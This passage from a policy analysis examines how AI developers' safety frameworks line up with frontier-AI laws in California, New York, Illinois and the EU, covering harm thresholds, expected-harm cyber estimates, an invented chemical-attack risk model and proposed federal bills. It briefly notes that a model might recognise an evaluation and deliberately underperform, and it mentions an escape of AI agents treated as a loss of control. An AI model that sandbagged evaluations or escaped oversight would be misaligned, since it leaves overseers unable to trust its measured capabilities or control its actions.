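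Anthropic's COVID-scale threshold doesn't breach the state laws, because the company relies on a separate compliance framework to meet them, which outsiders can overlook. Anterola and colleagues write that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, and that its voluntary policy therefore triggered nothing when Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, appeared in April 2026. That is true of the voluntary policy, but Anthropic had announced the previous December that its compliance framework included a tiered system covering cyber offence. It also gave Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive security work. A comparison of voluntary policies alone can't establish what a company has promised under SB 53.

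### An attempt to put thresholds on one scale

Anterola and colleagues looked for minimum thresholds that all developers could share, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. For cyberattacks, they convert a model's abilities into money. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × average harm per success.

One published method adds up the extra harm that AI makes possible across ten kinds of attack, from phishing by unskilled criminals to national-scale operations by states. It multiplies the total by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model.

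Their starting point is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To measure ability, they use a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, while the earlier models they list never did. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they get these results:

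| Who can use the model | Extra expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public API | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compare these amounts with $1 billion a year, a reference point borrowed from the state laws. To bring the amounts below that, safeguards would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what a public API allows.

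The inputs are much weaker than these figures suggest. The paper sets most of them by judgement, makes the ten kinds of attack add up to $500 billion, and cites no source for the release factors. It also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which it describes as most mature against phishing and other simple attacks. Those attacks make up 73% of the public-API total. Without them, about $18 billion a year remains, so the paper firmly concludes only that public access to such a model causes more than $1 billion a year in expected harm.

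That conclusion doesn't help much in placing a threshold. On the same assumptions, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, and one at GPT-5.5's level would add $55.9 billion, both about 50 times the reference point. The paper instead sets its minimum cyber threshold at the first complete attacks, because earlier models managed none, and says this choice doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

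Their proposed rule also has a statistical flaw. To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. But a single success is enough to put it above zero, however many attempts fail. To protect against chance, a developer would have to require a minimum success rate, such as a lower end above 5%.

The paper's threshold for automated AI research is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months, with no estimate of harm. Three months at that rate gives 12 months of extra progress, the same as doubling the rate for a year, which is how Anthropic describes its own threshold. By the paper's calculation, Mythos Preview raised the rate to about 2.7 times normal. Faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner, but the threshold doesn't measure casualties or damage, so meeting it can't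 show that a framework covers the incidents in state law.

### Why expected harm is a different test

Both the state laws and the study use the figure of $1 billion. The laws apply it to a single incident, while the study applies it to a year's total. Two rows of the study's calculation for Mythos Preview on a public API show how far apart those tests are:

| | Phishing and account takeover | Attacks on critical infrastructure |
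|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts per year | 16 million | 1.2 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 12% | 0.2% |
| Extra successful attacks per year | 1.92 million | 0.0024 |
| Average harm per success | $10,000 | $3 billion |
| Extra expected harm per year | $19.2 billion | $7.2 million |

Phishing adds 19 times the yearly reference amount, but a typical phishing incident falls far below the state-law damage threshold. A typical infrastructure attack would cause three times the damage needed to meet that threshold, although such attacks add less than 1% of the yearly reference amount. A company that used the yearly total would therefore focus on phishing and ignore attacks on power stations, the reverse of the correct priority under state law.

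The paper acknowledges that its yearly total is not the legal test. A total above $1 billion on its scale indicates broad exposure to many small crimes, and the paper does not claim that any single incident would reach the statutory figure.

To apply a single-incident test, a company also has to estimate how harm varies from one attack to the next, because some attacks can exceed the $1 billion legal threshold even when the average does not. The study assumes that AI would add 0.35 successful attacks per year on software suppliers, with average harm of $500 million. If one in ten of those attacks caused more than $1 billion in harm, there would be 0.035 such incidents per year, about 15 times as many as the infrastructure attacks in the table.

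The conduct must also qualify. The study's cyber model covers people who misuse AI, so many of the attacks it counts would fall under the EU's cyber offence category but not under the state definition.

### Showing that a threshold catches a 50-person incident

A company can adapt the study's method to the legal test by examining the most capable model that would still fall below its threshold. If even that model adds little to the chance of an incident with more than 50 casualties, the threshold is low enough. The work has five steps:

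1. Choose scenarios of the size in the law, not only the worst ones imaginable.
2. Divide each scenario into the stages that an attacker must complete.
3. Estimate the chance of completing each stage with and without the model.
4. Estimate what share of successful attacks would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
5. Compare the increase with a limit that the company set beforehand.

Suppose ten groups a year try to attack a crowded place with a chemical weapon. The invented figures below compare their chances of success without AI and with a model just under the company's threshold.

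| Stage | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the attack | 50% | 80% |
| Obtaining materials | 20% | 20% |
| Making the weapon | 10% | 20% |
| Releasing it | 50% | 50% |
| Completing all four | 0.5% | 1.6% |

With ten attempts a year, the number of successful attacks rises from 0.05 to 0.16 per year. If 40% of successful attacks kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, incidents large enough for the law to cover go from one every 50 years to about one every 16 years. The threshold fails the test because a model below it more than triples their frequency.

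The company could easily miss this. If a successful attack harms 60 people on average, the model adds 6.6 expected casualties a year, which looks reassuringly low compared with the figure of 50. If the company plans only for attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, and one successful attack in 1,000 is that deadly, it would expect one such attack about every 6,000 years. Either calculation could lead it to release the model without further safeguards.

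The result depends on how the company divides the attack into stages. If there were two independent ways to obtain the materials, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance of obtaining them would be 36%, and all the attack frequencies would rise by 80%. Anterola and colleagues warn that models of biological attacks understate the danger if they include only one route through such a stage.

For biological weapons, most of these inputs don't exist. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from the initial idea to evading detection, and find no public test that is hard enough for current models, covers the whole process and is accepted across companies. There are also almost no modern attacks to check the estimates against. They therefore describe what a threshold would require but don't set one. The threshold they describe is for mass-casualty attacks, as the companies'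 own thresholds are, and they accept that it "under-triggers" compared with the state figure.

Company experiments leave similar doubts. In Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on weapons protocols as those without it, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised this to 1.97 times. Both results were just below the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small, the results had no confidence intervals, and a model might recognise such a trial and deliberately perform worse. A doubled score on a written protocol also does not measure how many more people an attack would injure.

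Expert estimates are still worth collecting, because the state laws require a developer to deal with foreseeable risks, and a written analysis shows what the company foresaw. But a company that can't produce credible numbers can take the simpler option of defining the threshold by the help a model gives and stating that the size of the attack doesn't matter. For example, its framework could say, "We apply these safeguards to any model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a chemical or biological weapon, even one that could harm only a few dozen people." That wording may cover more than the law requires, but it doesn't leave out attacks that would cause between 50 and several thousand casualties.

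### The missing limit on acceptable risk

A company can compare the increase with a limit only if it has set one. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. OpenAI's legal framework refers to "acceptable levels" of risk and to safety margins, without giving a probability. Anthropic's voluntary policy calls for a strong argument that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. An outsider can't tell from either wording whether one extra attack every 25 years would be acceptable.

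Outside assessments have mostly looked at what frameworks contain. The most thorough, by Stelling and colleagues, scored 12 developers against 65 criteria, according to Zhu. METR's survey of 12 policies found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and accountability measures in all 12. A count like METR's does not distinguish a threshold for a COVID-scale event from one for an attack with 50 victims. An assessment designed around the three laws would also have to check whether a framework counts serious injuries, covers models still in testing, and specifies how likely an incident must be before the company acts.

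Developers have a reason to leave probabilities out of their frameworks. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalises a developer for breaking its own framework rather than for missing a shared minimum, so publishing a probability gives the state something more to enforce. The Code goes a little further by requiring signatories to estimate probabilities, but they can express the estimates in words and don't always have to publish them.

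## Updating the framework when a legal definition changes

Several bodies can change the definitions a safety framework relies on, sometimes with only a few months' notice. A developer therefore needs to know who can change each definition, and to write the framework so that a change in one law requires editing only a few lines.

### Who can change each definition

| Definition | Who can change it | How |
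|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the criteria for designating models | European Commission | Delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block |
| EU definition of systemic risk | European Parliament and Council | New legislation amending the AI Act |
| The 10^23 test and the one-third rule for modified models | European Commission | New version of its guidelines |
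| All California definitions | Legislature and governor | Bill; the Department of Technology recommends updates to three of them |
| All New York definitions | Legislature and governor | Bill; the state's AI office can recommend changes, and can interpret the text by rule |

A delegated act lets the Commission adjust specific parts of a law without new legislation. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold, so no change had taken effect by then. The guidelines are easier to change, because the Commission can revise them without giving Parliament or the Council a veto.

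California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. The legislature doesn't have to adopt them. The department must consider how early and how easily developers can tell whether a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. It must also consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

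The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow, according to AGORA's copy of the act. It has no such duty towards the EU's threshold. Congress could therefore influence California's definitions even with a law that left SB 53 in force.

This review need not consider the casualty figure or the list of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, because that definition is not one of the three it covers. A separate bill could still change either, and OpenAI has already asked for amendments to SB 53 because of the Hugging Face break-in.

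A California bill normally takes effect on the 1 January after the governor signs it. If the legislature acted on the department's first report during 2027, the new definition would usually apply from 1 January 2028. An urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote, can take effect immediately.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. But if California changes the figures in its definitions, New York's stay the same until its own legislature acts, because New York copied the definitions into its statute instead of referring to California's. The legislature can act quickly, since the current text took 80 days from introduction to signature.

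### How far New York's rulemaking power reaches

New York's AI office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". This probably lets the office interpret words that the law leaves undefined, such as "serious injury", or "controlling" in the definition of an affiliate. It can't change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, because a rule can't contradict the statute it implements.

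An interpretation can still change which models the law covers. The statute doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate synthetic training data counts. A rule that counted it could make a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations a frontier model, even if the threshold stayed the same. The developer could challenge the rule, but the statute's list of what to count is open-ended.

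The office may also consider new reporting and publication requirements. Examples in the New York State Senate text include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. Such a rule could require developers to change a framework even if every definition stayed the same.

From 1 January 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends to the article. Unlike California's review, this report can cover any part of the law, including catastrophic risk.

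A New York rule would not bind California, even where the two states' laws use the same words. If New York decided that a broken arm was a serious injury, a company could adopt that reading for both states or add a note to its framework that applies only in New York. Using the wider reading in both states is simpler and should add little work unless it changes which tests the company has to run.

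### Illinois and the federal proposals

Illinois has enacted a third state law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) calls it similar to the California and New York laws, but notes that only Illinois requires third-party audits. The audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Before extending its state annex to Illinois, a developer should compare the Illinois definitions with California's word by word, because small differences in wording matter, as "serious injury" and "no meaningful human oversight" show.

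Congress has several proposals before it, none of which is law:

| Proposal | What it would add | Effect on state definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Independent verification and transparency duties aimed at frontier developers | Would block state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | A federal framework duty, yearly audits and emergency orders | Would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
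| FRONTIER Act, revised version | A federal regulator and evaluations, without binding safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Leaves stronger state laws in force |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and liability for developers | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

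The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, shows how a federal definition could look almost the same as the state ones but differ in what it covers. The bill uses the states' compute threshold and their casualty and damage figures, with a company test based on both revenue and spending. But it also covers help with a "cyber weapon", which the state definitions don't mention. A human-directed ransomware attack, which the state definitions exclude, could therefore qualify under the bill if a single incident caused enough harm.

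The bill also replaces the states' "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". A framework that measured only whether a model performs like an expert would need another test that compares the model's help with what people can already find.

The bill drops the states' requirement that a reportable incident involve death or injury. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any theft of its weights. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably have qualified as a loss of control if the models were above the compute threshold.

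The bill would also set a general standard for acceptable risk, which most frameworks lack. A model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Independent verifiers would apply this standard to the largest developers. The standard would still leave room for argument, because a company could justify a larger risk by predicting larger benefits.

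A new Commerce Department official could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. Raising the revenue and spending thresholds makes sense as prices rise, but preventing the official from lowering the compute threshold is a mistake. The official would have to take account of more efficient algorithms and hardware, which are a reason to lower it.

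States couldn't fill the gap either, because the July version would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas it covers, including for models below 10^26 operations. A state might argue that "new" protects laws already in force, but the Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

The Great American AI Act draft would instead displace state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, and it defines development as what a developer does before deployment. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that this provision could cover all three state frontier laws. The draft could also displace laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists one such law, a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

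A safety framework covers both development and deployment, so courts might have to decide which parts a state could still enforce. States would be most likely to lose the power to enforce testing before release, but they might still enforce a promise to monitor a released model. The preemption would end after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so a company should mark its state annex as suspended instead of deleting it.

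The newest federal proposals would leave more of the state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would displace stronger state laws. If one of them passed, its definitions would probably apply alongside the state ones, and a framework would need a federal annex too.

The SAFE AI Act draft, which its sponsors released in outline on 19 November, would also allow a federal body to require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which none of the three current laws measures. Existing capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a company would have to start measuring how quickly its models improve. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which leaves time to develop a way to measure this.

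### Citing a definition that may change

A framework should keep all its legal definitions in one annex, each with its section number and the date of the version used. The main text can then refer to the annex. The annex should quote the state definition's list of conduct in full, because engineers need to see it. The list should not be paraphrased elsewhere, since restating a definition can introduce errors like OpenAI's omission of serious injuries.

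The annex could start from these references:

| Term | California Business and Professions Code | New York General Business Law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | § 22757.11(i) | § 1420(9) | Articles 3(63) and 51 |
| Covered company | § 22757.11(h) and (j) | § 1420(8) and (10) | Article 3(3) |
| Harm | § 22757.11(c) | § 1420(3) | Article 3(65) |
| Reportable incident | § 22757.11(d) | § 1420(4) | Article 3(49) |

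The date in a citation matters because a section's text can change while its number stays the same. New York's repealed article also had its definitions in section 1420, so a reader could follow an undated citation to the wrong definitions.

Section numbers can also be wrong. The July version of the FRONTIER Act refers to the compute threshold in "subsection (l)" of its definitions, but the definitions are numbered, and the threshold is in paragraph (12). L is the twelfth letter, so somebody probably changed the letters to numbers and missed the cross-references. Writing the name of the term beside each citation makes such a mistake easy to spot.

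A company must also choose whether to cite a definition as it stood on a fixed date or "as amended". A fixed citation can leave out a model that the law has started to cover. An "as amended" citation expands the framework automatically, perhaps before staff have prepared the tests. This expansion adds little legal risk in the state that changed its law, since the company must comply there anyway. But if the framework uses one definition for both states, a change in California would also widen what the company has promised in New York.

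This clause avoids both problems:

> "Frontier model" has the meaning given in the definitions annex for each state, as in force on the date shown there. If a state changes its definition, we apply the new one under that state's law from the day it takes effect.

### When to review and publish

January is a good time for the yearly review that both states require, because the company then knows its revenue for the previous year and California's recommendations are due. The framework should also name the events that trigger an earlier review:

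- a legislature passes a bill that changes a definition, or a governor signs one
- New York's AI office proposes a rule
- the Commission adopts a delegated act or revises its guidelines, or a new version of the Code of Practice appears
- Congress passes a law on frontier models
- a court or regulator interprets a term differently from the company
- the company passes a compute or revenue threshold, buys another developer, or enters a new market.

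One person should be responsible for watching each source. The review should begin when a bill passes, not when it takes effect, because the company may need months to test a model that the law is about to cover.

California and New York require a large developer to publish any "material" change to its framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, but neither state defines "material". A useful guide is the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which refers to a significant change to the framework, including to how the company assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk. By that standard, raising the novice success rate that triggers safeguards from 15% to 25% would be material, but correcting a section number would not.

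It is less clear whether a framework counts as modified when it automatically follows a change in the law. The company could argue that it made no modification because it didn't edit the text. But the framework now covers different models, and readers can't see that from the old text. Publishing an updated annex with a one-sentence reason takes little work and avoids the dispute.

The 30 days should run from internal approval, since that is when the company adopts the change. If a signatory to the Code approved a change to the core text of its framework on Monday 1 March 2027, it would have to give the change to the AI Office within five business days, by 8 March, and release the public version by 31 March. The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and the company can use the same explanation for the states.

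A framework may need revision even when no definition has changed. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company that hires one may have to rewrite its framework's passage on outside assessors. If the change is material and the company approves it on 18 December 2026, California law requires the company to publish it by 17 January 2027.

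The company should keep every old version of the framework, with the dates on which it applied. If an attorney general alleges that the company skipped a test in May, the case will depend on what the company promised in the version that applied in May.

### If California lowered its threshold to 10^25

California's Department of Technology is unlikely to recommend lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Its task is to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and 10^25 FLOP is about a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so raising the threshold would be easier to justify. The legislature could still lower it to cover dangerous models behind the frontier, which it has acknowledged may one day need further legislation. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also match the EU's.

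Suppose the governor signs such a bill in September 2027, it takes effect on 1 January 2028, and New York and the EU change nothing. An established lab with $15 billion in revenue offers one model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and an older one trained with 4 × 10^25. All three laws already cover the newer model. The lab already has systemic-risk duties for the older model in the EU, and the bill would make that model a frontier model in California but not in New York.

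The lab would have to apply its California framework to the older model, report critical safety incidents involving the model within 15 days, and include any assessment of the model's in-house use in its regular summaries to the state. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would also cover the model. The lab would not need a transparency report until it released a substantially modified version of the model.

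If the lab used a common core with separate state and EU annexes, most of the document would stay the same:

| Passage | What changes |
|---|---|
| Definitions annex | The California entry for "frontier model" gets a new figure and date |
| List of covered models | The older model is now marked as covered in California |
| Core tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Nothing, because they already cover the older model for the EU |
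| State annex | Tests for murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model extend to the older model, for California only |
| Security | The lab adds protection for the older model's unreleased weights if it had relied on the Code's exemption for less capable models |
| Incident reporting | California's deadline applies to the older model; New York's does not |
| EU annex | Nothing |
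| Changelog | A new entry gives the reason for the change |

Unless the bill includes a grace period, the lab needs a published framework that covers the older model by 1 January. It should therefore finish testing in the autumn and publish before the new year. The 30-day rule would not extend this deadline, although on its own it would allow the lab to publish a revision approved on 20 December as late as 19 January.

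A company with no previous duties in California would have far more to do. For example, a European developer with $800 million in revenue and a largest training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would become subject to all of the state's duties. Its EU framework would already include most of the tests, but it would have to add the state definition of harm and publish the whole framework, not just a summary. California could then penalise it for breaking its own promises, and the state's whistleblower chapter would protect its safety staff.

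Other companies could become covered because of their old models. A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit, so a company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 could qualify even if it had since withdrawn the model. If the company still had the weights, it would have to consider the risk of theft, because catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model. Epoch AI lists about 30 models with training compute between the two thresholds.

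If California instead raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, its law would no longer cover either of the lab's models, while New York's would still cover the larger one. The lab could then remove its California promises, but it would have to keep the same tests for New York and the EU.
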